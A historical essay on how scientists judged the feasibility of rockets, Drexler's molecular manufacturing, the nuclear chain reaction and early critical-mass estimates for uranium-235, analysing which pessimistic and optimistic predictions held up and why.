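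Clarke had been too pessimistic himself. In 1950 he calculated that a return trip with a landing would need a mass ratio of about 70, even with the best conceivable chemical fuel and atmospheric braking at the end. He concluded that a ship big enough for a crew would weigh many thousands of tons, and called the trip a "virtual impossibility" for a chemical rocket unless it refuelled in orbit. Apollo made the trip without refuelling. It kept the ship for the journey home in lunar orbit and sent down only a light lander, so it did not have to land the fuel for the return to Earth and lift it off again. Like Newcomb with his metal sheet, Clarke had done the calculation for only one method, though he did at least name an alternative.

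In 1945 people were still drawing bad conclusions about rockets, even from correct calculations. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told the House of Lords in May that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel. He was right, and he let his listeners infer that a weapon with so small a payload was not worth building. That was reasonable for ordinary explosives, but not for the atomic bomb, which the United States dropped in August. In December Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was impossible "for many years". Clarke estimated that a rocket to carry the five-ton bomb would weigh about 200 tons, against 14 for the V-2. Soviet engineers built such a rocket, flew it successfully in August 1957 and used it to launch Sputnik that October. Twelve years is arguably "many years",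 so Bush's forecast holds up better than Clarke allowed, but he was wrong to advise that "we can leave that out of our thinking".

### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer Eric Drexler takes Tsiolkovsky as the model for a method he calls exploratory engineering, the analysis of designs that known physics permits but present tools cannot make. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, such a design leads to an understanding of what some future factory could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

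The exploratory engineer uses only well-tested physics and chooses designs that are easy to analyse over ones that perform well. Because the product won't be sold, it can be heavy, slow and wasteful, with wide margins for whatever the analysis has left out. If such a design works on paper, later engineers with better tools should manage at least as much. The result is a lower bound on what can be achieved, not a forecast of what will be built, when, or at what price.

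Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler on rockets. Early in the twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking skill to build a large space vehicle. But the physics of propulsion was well understood, and engineers could estimate the weight and strength of a large aluminium structure reasonably well, so those who studied the question were confident that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit.

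Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper fits this description less well than Drexler suggests. He used the theoretical maximum exhaust speed, which left no margin, and concluded that propellant weighing six times as much as the rocket would almost be enough to escape Earth. At an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s, the propellant must weigh eleven times as much as the rocket. He also repeated a false report that iron becomes dozens of times stronger in liquid air. He acknowledged that the solution would take "a thousand times more work than I have done". His conclusion that a rocket could escape Earth survived because staging could make up the difference.

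The British Interplanetary Society designed a Moon ship with six tiers of small rocket motors, 168 in each of the five lower tiers, which the crew would shed as they burned out. The Society now accepts that the ship could never have performed as required, and that the members who wanted to work on less ambitious targets were right. People did reach the Moon, but this design gave no good reason to think they could, because a design that would fail can't set a lower bound on what is possible.

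### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler developed the method for a much more disputed purpose. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and, in far more technical detail, *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued that machines a few millionths of a millimetre across could build large objects by guiding individual molecules into place. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he claimed that a factory of such machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, that each device would perform over a million operations a second, and that the factory would make a one-kilogram object in under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms. At one atom per operation, that rate requires some five million billion devices working in parallel, so the proposal depends on factories that can make more factories.

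Drexler's *Nanosystems* devotes a chapter to the worry that heat will shake the tools about. A tool held with stiffness k at absolute temperature T typically strays from its position by √(k_B T/k), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is 0.02 nanometres, a fifth of the permitted error. Stiff materials are therefore essential, and Drexler chose diamond and similar structures.

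The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C60, objected that chemistry does not work this way. In a 2001 article he argued that a reaction involves a dozen or so neighbouring atoms, and that the machine would have to control all of them at once. It would need many fingers, which would not fit into the space because they are themselves made of atoms (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

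Drexler replied that he had proposed no such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against the right spot on the workpiece. Enzymes and ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, already carry out precise reactions without fingers. In their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley argued that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make crystalline silicon or steel. If the factory was to work without water, he said, Drexler had to explain what chemistry would replace the enzymes, because pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would guide the molecules, without enzymes or solvent.

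Ribosomes refute the fingers argument as a general prohibition, but they do not show that dry tools can build diamond. Smalley was asking for evidence of that, and Drexler had none. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the British physicist Richard Jones agrees that machines the size of single molecules are possible, because cells are full of them. But in *NanoDebate* (2005) he argued that biology does not necessarily prove that Drexler's version is possible. The cell's machines are floppy and work amid constant random jostling by surrounding molecules, whereas Drexler's are stiff and have to resist it.

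The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable guide. It judged that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. In the terms used here, the committee found that molecular manufacturing was not ruled out, while Drexler holds that he has shown it to be possible in principle.

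The committee had reason to single out error rates, because the yield of perfect parts depends exponentially on them. If a part takes a million operations and one operation in a million goes wrong, 37 per cent of the parts come out perfect. If one in 100,000 goes wrong, only about one part in 22,000 is perfect. Nobody has measured the error rate for a machine of this kind. Rocket engineers faced an equally sensitive formula, but they could measure an engine's exhaust speed on a test stand. Drexler's designs include ways to detect and discard faulty parts, which would reduce the problem if they work.

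The economist Robin Hanson accepts far more of the case. His *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, says that physical law does allow the factory and that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. He objects to Drexler's suggestion that the factory could arrive soon and suddenly, because the only argument he finds for it is that a finished factory would work fast. Hanson guessed that the 27 years since Drexler's first book had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, those percentages would leave 63 to 243 years. His objection to the timing does not depend on these guesses, because a lower bound on what can be achieved does not show when it will be achieved.

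Nobody has built a molecular factory, and the evidence since 2006 has not settled whether anyone can. The Space Review reports that by 2004 the US government's nanotechnology programme had dropped all mention of atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's later name for the idea, from its strategic plan. Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that developing it might take less than a decade with substantial funding and agreement on a route, but Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort in the federal programme. The other scientists it interviewed thought an advanced version was further off.

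A recent forum post, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, argues that the space of possible designs is so large that any proof of impossibility would have to be very robust. This is correct, but it supports only the claim that the factory is not ruled out. One commenter, who had followed the work since the 1990s, recalled that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's long project to build diamond-like structures mechanically had petered out because the surfaces were so hard to work with. This is one reader's recollection about one family of materials. Drexler now favours starting with soft materials, such as proteins and folded DNA, and using them to build harder machines in stages. Jones also thinks soft materials are a more promising start, but he doubts that they can lead to the hard machines.

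## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933–1942

By 1933 physicists had known for thirty years that atoms hold far more energy than any fuel, and they could release it one nucleus at a time by firing particles at a target. Nobody knew whether the process could give out more energy than it took in. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that it could not. *The Times*, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

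In other reports he was more careful. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) have him limiting his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The Hokitika Guardian (1933), a New Zealand newspaper, reported a broadcast that November in which he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes". The careful version was true, but the one in *The Times* turned out to be false within ten years.

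### Rutherford's arithmetic

Rutherford was thinking of an experiment that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had done in his own laboratory. They used a high voltage to drive protons, the nuclei of hydrogen, into lithium. A proton that entered a lithium nucleus split it into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is the energy a proton gains from one volt, and burning releases only a few of them per atom. A proton driven by a million volts carries 1 MeV, so one that split a nucleus released about 17 times the energy it carried.

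But hits were very rare, because a nucleus is tiny and its positive charge repels the proton. Badash and colleagues give the rate as one proton in 100 million. Accelerating that many protons through a million volts takes 100 million MeV, and the single hit releases 17 MeV, so the experimenter puts in about six million times as much energy as he gets out. Protons accelerated through only 20,000 volts take less energy but hit less often. Even if they hit just as often, the experimenter would still put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as he got out.

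Rutherford's reasoning was sound for charged particles fired at a solid target. Nobody can aim at a single nucleus, and a proton passing through solid lithium soon loses its energy to electrons. To break even at a million volts, one proton in 17 would have had to hit a nucleus. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, a rival accelerator, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". According to *The Manhattan Project*, Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

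It did not apply to neutrons, which have no charge, and Rutherford knew this. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons were extraordinarily good at transforming nuclei, and that this opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin suggests that Rutherford had foreseen an atomic weapon and deliberately played down the prospect. Rutherford did tell a senior defence official around 1930 that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country. But if he had been trying to hide the idea, he is unlikely to have told a public audience in 1936 what was missing.

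Rutherford also made a much weaker argument. He told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry about atomic disintegration, because anything of the kind that could happen would already have happened by itself on "this ancient planet".

### Szilard's chain

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled from Germany to London, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. According to Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, such pronouncements irritated Szilard and led him to look for a way to prove Rutherford wrong. As he crossed Southampton Row at a traffic light, he imagined an element whose nucleus would split when it absorbed one neutron and release two. Those two could split two more nuclei, and so on, so the reaction would supply its own projectiles.

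The multiplication factor, k, determines whether such a chain keeps going. It is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is 2, a single neutron becomes about 10^24 after 80 generations, enough to split every atom in nearly half a kilogram of uranium. If k is less than 1, the chain dies out however many neutrons start it.

A chain reaction required a nucleus that absorbed one neutron and released two, in a way that could continue. No known law prevented this, but nobody knew of such a nucleus, so nobody had shown that a chain reaction was possible in principle. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau named the same condition in 1934 when asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Niels Bohr, who had worked out much of the theory of the atom, was less hopeful. He said in 1936 that practical nuclear energy seemed to get more remote as knowledge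 of nuclear reactions advanced.

Szilard's own proposals did not work. He visited Rutherford to propose a two-step chain in which helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Both steps relied on charged particles, nearly all of which would have been lost at each step. Szilard told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office".

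Szilard's first candidate for a neutron chain reaction was beryllium, which physicists then wrongly thought was unstable. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Removing a neutron from a beryllium nucleus takes about 1.7 MeV. A fast neutron can do this, but the two neutrons that come out share the remaining energy, and after a step or two none has enough to free another.

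Szilard then suspected indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. Experiments in 1938 explained the extra forms without any splitting, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard had been working through the elements and "had not quite reached uranium". That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element of medium weight, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons.

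### Ten per cent

Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the barium as a product of the uranium nucleus splitting into two large pieces, a process Frisch named fission. They calculated that each split released about 200 MeV. A slow neutron with a fraction of an electronvolt could trigger it, so fission did not have the unfavorable energy balance of Cockcroft and Walton's method. It was still unknown whether fission released neutrons and, if so, how many.

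Physicists had good reason to expect fission to release neutrons. A uranium nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron contains at least 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium and krypton, the heaviest stable forms of those two elements together contain only 132, which leaves a surplus of at least 12. The fragments could lose this surplus by emitting neutrons or by beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. Only the emitted neutrons could help a chain reaction, and physicists could not yet predict from theory how many there would be.

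Szilard, by then in New York, was sure that the fragments must emit neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep the matter secret. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to speak to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, who had just arrived there from Italy. As Szilard later recalled, Rabi came back with Fermi's answer, "Nuts!", and they went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission would release neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it, and that he would "get excited" if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him the same chance of dying.

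The story rests on Szilard's memory, and the ten per cent seems to cover both the emission of neutrons and the chain reaction. By Anderson's account, Fermi himself raised the possibility of a chain reaction at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, and three days later he was back at Columbia listing the experiments to do at once. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's recollection that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science, but disagreed from the start about how to act with a war approaching.

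Frisch was also doubtful. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction, Frisch concluded that fission could not release enough neutrons, because otherwise there would be no uranium deposits left. This was Rutherford's argument about the ancient planet, applied to uranium. But the surviving deposits show only that natural ore does not explode in the ground, and purified uranium in a designed arrangement could behave differently.

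### Counting neutrons

The first difficulty was to detect the few new neutrons released by fission among the many used to cause it. At Columbia, Szilard and Walter Zinn told them apart by speed. Gamma rays from radium knock fairly slow neutrons out of beryllium, so any fast neutrons that appeared when they put uranium beside such a source had to come from fission. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Zinn saw the fast neutrons in a single afternoon.

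In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski used a different method. They put a neutron source in the middle of a tank and measured the density of slow neutrons at different distances from it, with and without uranium in the liquid. They then added up the density over the whole volume to get the total number of slow neutrons, which was about 5 per cent higher with uranium present. They published first, in March. By the end of April the Paris group had estimated about 3.5 neutrons per fission, while the Columbia group's estimate was about two. The modern value is a little over 2.4.

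For a chain reaction, the number of neutrons released per neutron absorbed matters more than the number released per fission, because uranium absorbs some neutrons without splitting. *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (Anderson, Fermi and Szilard, 1939) reports a measurement of the first number, made in a tank of 540 litres of manganese sulphate solution. The experimenters put a radium-beryllium neutron source in the centre and surrounded it with 52 cans, each 60 centimetres tall, which they either left empty or filled with about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide in total. Slow neutrons make manganese radioactive, so the experimenters could stir the solution and measure the activity of a sample to find the total number of slow neutrons, without mapping them or assuming that they had spread out evenly.

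The activity was about 10 per cent higher with uranium in the cans. In a second experiment they replaced some of the oxide with a mixture of sand and manganese that absorbed slow neutrons equally well, and found that the uranium absorbed about half as many slow neutrons as the source emitted. The rest is bookkeeping. For every 100 neutrons from the source:

1. The solution absorbed 100 when the cans were empty and 110 when they held uranium.
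2. The uranium absorbed another 50 as slow neutrons, which makes 160 in all.
3. The source supplied only 100, so the uranium must have released 60.
4. Sixty released for 50 absorbed is 1.2 neutrons per neutron absorbed.

This leaves out the neutrons that uranium captures while they are still slowing down, at certain intermediate speeds known as resonances. These captures cause no fission, so the uranium must have released additional neutrons to make up for them. Anderson remembered that the discussion was making no progress until Fermi excused himself for about 20 minutes and came back with a rough estimate. It raised the result from 1.2 to "perhaps 1.5". The modern value for natural uranium is about 1.34.

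Uranium released more neutrons than it absorbed, and the paper concluded that a chain reaction was possible if something could slow the neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The tank used in the experiment was far from sustaining one. If the uranium released 75 neutrons for every 100 from the source, 75 of the 175 neutrons in the tank came from fission. Each neutron then led to an average of about 0.43 new ones, a ratio called k, which must reach 1 for a chain reaction to sustain itself.

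### Why water fails and graphite works

*Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes the chain reaction as a competition between four things that can happen to a neutron. It can escape, or an impurity can capture it, or uranium can capture it without splitting, or it can cause a fission. Reactor physicists write the same competition as a product. For a reactor so large that no neutrons escape,

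k = η × ε × p × f

The table defines each factor and gives approximate modern values for natural uranium. The water column is for a uniform mixture with three hydrogen atoms per uranium atom. The graphite column is for a good lattice, with lumps of uranium at regular intervals in a block of graphite.

| Factor | Meaning | Water mixture | Graphite lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | Neutrons released per slow neutron absorbed in uranium | 1.34 | 1.34 |
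| ε | Gain from fissions caused by neutrons that are still fast | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| p | Share of neutrons that slow down without being captured on the way | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| f | Share of slow neutrons absorbed by uranium and not by the other material | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| k | Product of the four | 0.83 | 1.07 |

The neutrons have to slow down because slow ones are much more likely to split uranium-235, the rare isotope that undergoes most of the fissions. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The other 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, which captures neutrons at the resonances. A material that slows neutrons is called a moderator. Hydrogen slows them most quickly, because its nucleus weighs almost the same as a neutron and takes half the neutron's energy in an average collision, but it also absorbs slow neutrons.

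The designer of a water reactor therefore has to trade p against f. With plenty of water, neutrons slow down quickly and p is high, but the hydrogen absorbs so many that f is low. With little water, f rises, but neutrons spend longer at the speeds at which uranium-238 captures them, so p falls. Anderson and colleagues described this trade-off in 1939 and could not tell whether k would exceed 1 even at the best proportion. We now know that k does not exceed 1 for natural uranium in ordinary water, although putting the uranium in lumps brings it close.

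Carbon nuclei are twelve times as heavy as neutrons, so a neutron needs more than a hundred collisions to slow down in graphite, compared with about 18 in hydrogen. But a carbon nucleus is about a hundred times less likely than a hydrogen nucleus to absorb it. The uranium has to be in lumps here too, because a uniform mixture with graphite also can't sustain a chain reaction. In a lattice of lumps, most neutrons slow down in the graphite and pass the resonance speeds, at which uranium readily captures them, before they meet uranium again. Those that reach a lump at a resonance speed are captured near its surface, so the uranium inside captures few of them.

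Fermi and Szilard both turned to graphite in the summer of 1939. Szilard convinced himself that it would work, though by Anderson's account he had no hard evidence and argued only that it would be too risky to assume otherwise. The decisive factor was now how many neutrons graphite absorbs. Nobody had yet measured this accurately, and Szilard asked the government for $6,000 to do so.

### From 0.87 to 1

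A ton and a half of graphite arrived at Columbia early in 1940. Fermi and Anderson stacked the bricks around a neutron source and measured how many neutrons reached various points, using pieces of rhodium foil that became radioactive. The foil lost half its radioactivity every 44 seconds and the counter was down the hall, so Fermi had 20 seconds to run there with it. They found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be the obvious choice.

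They next had to measure k for a lattice without building a whole reactor. Fermi built a column of the lattice, put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how fast the number of neutrons fell with height. He could calculate how much of the fall came from neutrons leaking out through the sides. If the number fell faster than leakage alone would explain, the lattice was absorbing more neutrons than it produced, and k for a very large pile would be less than 1. A slower fall meant that k would be more than 1.

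In September 1941 the group built a column of graphite and uranium oxide eight feet square and eleven feet high. They measured k = 0.87, which meant that a pile of that material could not sustain a chain reaction at any size. But k was only 13 per cent below the required value of 1, and the physicists knew several ways to raise it. They could buy purer graphite and uranium, since a few parts per million of some impurities were enough to lower k. They could also pack the uranium more densely, change the spacing of the lumps, and use uranium metal instead of the oxide.

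The work moved in 1942 to Chicago, where the teams built and measured 16 such test piles between mid-September and mid-November. On 16 November they began the full-sized pile in a squash court under the stands of the university's football ground. Once k for the lattice was above 1, only the escape of neutrons from the pile could prevent a self-sustaining chain reaction. Neutrons escape through the surface while fission happens throughout the volume, so the share that escapes falls as the pile grows.

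The builders could predict when the pile would sustain a chain reaction. In a pile with a steady source, each source neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. This total is about 8 when k is 0.87 and 100 when k is 0.99, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1. From the fifteenth layer on, the builders took a neutron count at the end of each shift, and Fermi used it to improve his estimate of the size at which k would reach 1. Anderson knew in advance that the fifty-seventh layer, which his night shift would finish on 1–2 December, would be enough, and Fermi had made him promise to lock the control rods in place and go to bed once it was finished.

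On the afternoon of 2 December 1942, George Weil drew out the last control rod in steps while Fermi checked each neutron count against a prediction from his slide rule. At the last step the count kept rising without levelling off, which showed that the chain reaction was sustaining itself. The pile contained about 350 tonnes of graphite and 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, and k, the neutron multiplication factor, had reached about 1.0006. Szilard had thought of the chain reaction nine years earlier, and Fermi had given it one chance in ten less than four years earlier.

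### Was ten per cent too low?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, argued that Fermi had no physical reason to say ten per cent. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but that was no evidence against it, because nobody would have done so by then even if it was possible. Yudkowsky called the chain reaction "the default projection from what was already known", and thought that calling it impossible implied some new physical fact. He suspected that Fermi was playing the part of the senior sceptic, and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

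Yudkowsky is right about the lack of a demonstration. His suspicion about Fermi's motives is a guess, and it fits badly with the fact that Fermi had already raised the possibility in public and started on the experiments. His most important claim, about the default projection, confuses a law of physics with a quantity that had not yet been measured. If fission had released no neutrons, or only one, no law of physics would have had to change. Physicists would have learned the number by measuring it, just as they did when it turned out to be 2.4. Anderson wrote that "nothing known then guaranteed the emission of neutrons".

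A slow neutron absorbed by natural uranium has about a 55 per cent chance of causing fission. Given the other factors for a good graphite lattice, a chain reaction can grow (k > 1) only if each fission releases at least 2.3 neutrons. The actual figure is only about 7 per cent higher. Columbia's first estimate of about two implied that a graphite lattice would fail, while the Paris estimate of 3.5 implied that it would easily succeed. In pure uranium-235, the chance of fission is about 86 per cent, so 1.2 neutrons per fission would be enough.

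A chain reaction in natural uranium and graphite was only just possible, and ten per cent was a reasonable estimate for it in January 1939. That estimate seems too low for a chain reaction of any kind, because the fragments had at least 12 surplus neutrons and it would have been somewhat surprising if fewer than 1.2 on average came out. Others saw this at the time. John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook on 26 January that neutrons, if emitted, could give a self-perpetuating reaction. In California, Robert Oppenheimer first claimed to have proved that fission was impossible, but within minutes of seeing the evidence he suggested that it should release neutrons.

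Yudkowsky soon partly withdrew the criticism. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* he accepted that every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on Earth still having a significant amount of uranium-235. Even plutonium, an artificial element that also sustains a chain reaction, was made when uranium-238 captured neutrons in a reactor that ran on uranium-235. If so, nuclear weapons had been "almost impossible", and Fermi's estimate might have been justified. Yudkowsky still could not see why the estimate should be ten per cent rather than two or fifty.

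He described the Chicago pile as, in effect, empty space with a scattering of uranium-235 dust. This understates the difficulty, because uranium-238, unlike empty space, absorbs neutrons. It absorbs about a third of the slow neutrons lost to natural uranium, in addition to those it captures at the resonances.

Whether a pile of natural uranium can work depends on when it is built, because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238. Their half-lives are 704 million and 4.5 billion years. Uranium-235 made up nearly a quarter of the Earth's uranium when the planet formed, and has since fallen to 0.7 per cent. No other nucleus that slow neutrons readily split has a half-life of more than about 16 million years, so any that the young Earth contained disappeared long ago. With the values in the table, a graphite pile of natural uranium stops working when the uranium-235 share falls below about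 0.6 per cent, which will happen in roughly 250 million years. Below about 0.36 per cent, some 800 million years from now, η drops below 1, and hardly any moderator could help.

This supports Yudkowsky's view that people were lucky in how much uranium-235 natural uranium contains, but not his conclusion that this luck might justify Fermi's estimate. A smaller share would have ruled out the easiest reactor, but people could still have separated the uranium-235 from a larger quantity of ore. Fermi also could not have had this reason in January 1939, because Bohr first suggested in February that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split, and confirming it took another year. Whether an estimate was reasonable depends on what the person making it knew. Fermi knew that uranium split, that the fragments had excess neutrons, and that nobody had yet counted any neutrons being released.

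### Oklo

In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon contained 0.717 per cent uranium-235 instead of the 0.720 per cent found elsewhere. In parts of the deposit the share was far lower, and the rock also contained elements produced by fission. The uranium had sustained a chain reaction between 1.7 and 2 billion years ago, with groundwater as the moderator. At that time uranium-235 made up 3 to 4 per cent of natural uranium, about the same proportion as in the fuel of modern reactors cooled by ordinary water.

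Rutherford and Frisch had both assumed that if nature allowed such a reaction, it would already have happened and left unmistakable damage. One had happened without leaving such damage, in a deposit that was later mined for uranium. When the reaction heated the rock, it drove out the water that slowed the neutrons, and the reaction died down until the water returned. This cycle continued for hundreds of thousands of years. By 1939 so much of the uranium-235 had decayed that wet ore could no longer sustain a chain reaction, so the deposits Frisch had in mind gave no sign that the same uranium could sustain one in graphite.

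## How much uranium a bomb needs, 1939–1945

The Chicago pile held about 40 tonnes of uranium and could not have exploded like a bomb. It ran on slow neutrons, and a chain reaction of slow neutrons heats the uranium and blows it apart before much of it has split. A bomb needs fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, so whether anyone could build one depended largely on how much of that isotope it would take. Physicists' estimates ranged from 600 grams to several tonnes. The accepted value today is about 46 kilograms for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235.

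### Why there is a critical size

A neutron released inside a lump of uranium travels in a straight line until it hits a nucleus. The average distance it travels is called the mean free path. If the lump is much smaller than that, most neutrons leave through the surface without hitting anything, and the chain reaction stops.

As with the Chicago pile, a bigger lump of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because its volume grows faster than its surface. Each fission by a fast neutron releases about two and a half new ones, and only one of these has to cause another fission, so the chain reaction can continue even if it loses about 60 per cent of its neutrons. The critical mass is the smallest amount of uranium that keeps the loss within this limit.

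The mean free path depends on how tightly the nuclei are packed and on their cross-section, which is the effective target area of a nucleus for a given reaction with a neutron. Physicists measure cross-sections in barns, units of 10^-24 square centimetres.

mean free path = 1 ÷ (nuclei per cubic centimetre × cross-section)

For a given material, the critical radius is a fixed multiple of the mean free path. If the assumed cross-section is twice the real one, the real mean free path and critical radius are both twice as large as expected. The critical mass is eight times as large, because it grows with the cube of the radius. This makes the estimate more sensitive to error than the Wrights' lift formula but less sensitive than the rocket equation.

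### Forty tonnes, and a formula without numbers

The French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate of a critical mass of uranium on 1 May 1939. According to Cameron Reed's *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, he calculated it as about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide, or 12 tonnes if a surrounding material reflected some of the neutrons back. Perrin may also have introduced the term "critical mass". In *A reader Inquires*, Reed (2004) asked whether anyone knew of a use earlier than Perrin's "mass critique".

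Perrin's figure was for natural uranium, in which only one nucleus in 140 is uranium-235. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), which compares seven early calculations, judges his method correct. But no amount of natural uranium oxide will sustain a chain reaction by itself, because the uranium-238 captures too many neutrons. Perrin's method gave a definite tonnage, so the values he put into it must have been too favourable.

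Six weeks later Rudolf Peierls, a German-born theorist at the University of Birmingham, submitted a more general analysis. He derived formulas for the critical radius in two extreme cases, one in which each fission releases barely more than one neutron and one in which it releases very many. He did not calculate a numerical example because he had no reliable cross-sections or neutron counts.

Reed, in *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, tested Peierls's two formulas with modern values for uranium-235, which falls between the two extremes. The average of the formulas gave a critical radius about 5 per cent larger than the method later used at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The resulting error in the mass is about 14 per cent. According to the 2025 comparison, Peierls set out to improve on Perrin's method "but did worse". The dispute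 hardly matters for judging feasibility, since a 14 per cent error in the mass would not change anyone's decision about whether to build a bomb. The theory was good enough by the summer of 1939, and later estimates went wrong mainly because people put inaccurate numbers into it.

### Six hundred grams

Otto Frisch, who had named fission, also came to Birmingham that summer. The British authorities classed him and Peierls as enemy aliens and kept them away from radar, but let them work on nuclear physics, which seemed less sensitive. Early in 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235. They wrote up their answer in a secret paper for the government, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), which has a plain summary and a technical part.

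They made four assumptions:

1. Almost every collision between a neutron and a uranium-235 nucleus causes fission, with a cross-section of 10 barns.
2. Hardly any neutrons scatter, meaning that they bounce off a nucleus without splitting it.
3. Each fission releases 2.3 neutrons.
4. The metal has a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre.

The first and fourth assumptions give a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres. With the second and third, Peierls's theory gives a critical radius of 0.8 times that, or 2.1 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that radius is smaller than a golf ball and weighs about 600 grams.

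The true figure is about 75 times larger. All four assumptions were wrong, but they did not all push the answer the same way.

| Quantity | Assumed in 1940 | Modern value | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission cross-section | 10 barns | 1.24 barns | Far too low |
| Scattering cross-section | None | About 4.6 barns | Too high |
| Neutrons per fission | 2.3 | About 2.6 | Slightly too high |
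| Density (g/cm³) | 15 | 18.9 | Too high |

Nearly all the error came from the cross-section. The value used, ten barns, is eight times the real one, and because critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, this lowered the estimate by a factor of about 500. Correcting only that number raises the estimate from 600 grams to about 315 kilograms.

The other corrections bring the figure down again. In denser metal a neutron meets a nucleus sooner, so the critical sphere is smaller. Its mass is inversely proportional to the square of the density, so correcting the density lowers the figure from 315 kilograms to about 200. Scattering lowers it further, because a neutron that bounces off nuclei takes a longer path out and has more chances to cause a fission. Scattering and the slightly higher number of neutrons per fission account for the rest of the drop to 46 kilograms. Frisch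 and Peierls therefore made one very large error that lowered their estimate and three smaller ones that together raised it by a factor of about seven.

### Was 10 barns a reasonable guess?

Nobody in 1940 had separated enough uranium-235 to measure how it responds to fast neutrons. Frisch and Peierls wrote that they based their claim that nearly every collision would cause fission on "rather simple theoretical arguments". Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, suggests that a measurement made in Paris influenced their choice of 10 barns for the fission cross-section. The Paris group had found 10 to 11 barns for fast neutrons in natural uranium, but that figure included every kind of collision, and most were scattering.

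Physicists who have studied the Frisch-Peierls memorandum still disagree about how bad the guess was. J. M. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that it was "not unreasonable at the time". *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls it physically wrong, and says that Frisch and Peierls ignored a large scattering cross-section that was already known and invented a fission cross-section twenty times the known one. It describes both choices as "vastly optimistic". That is fair if it means that they counted scattering collisions as fissions, because leaving out scattering would by itself have made their estimate of the critical mass too high.

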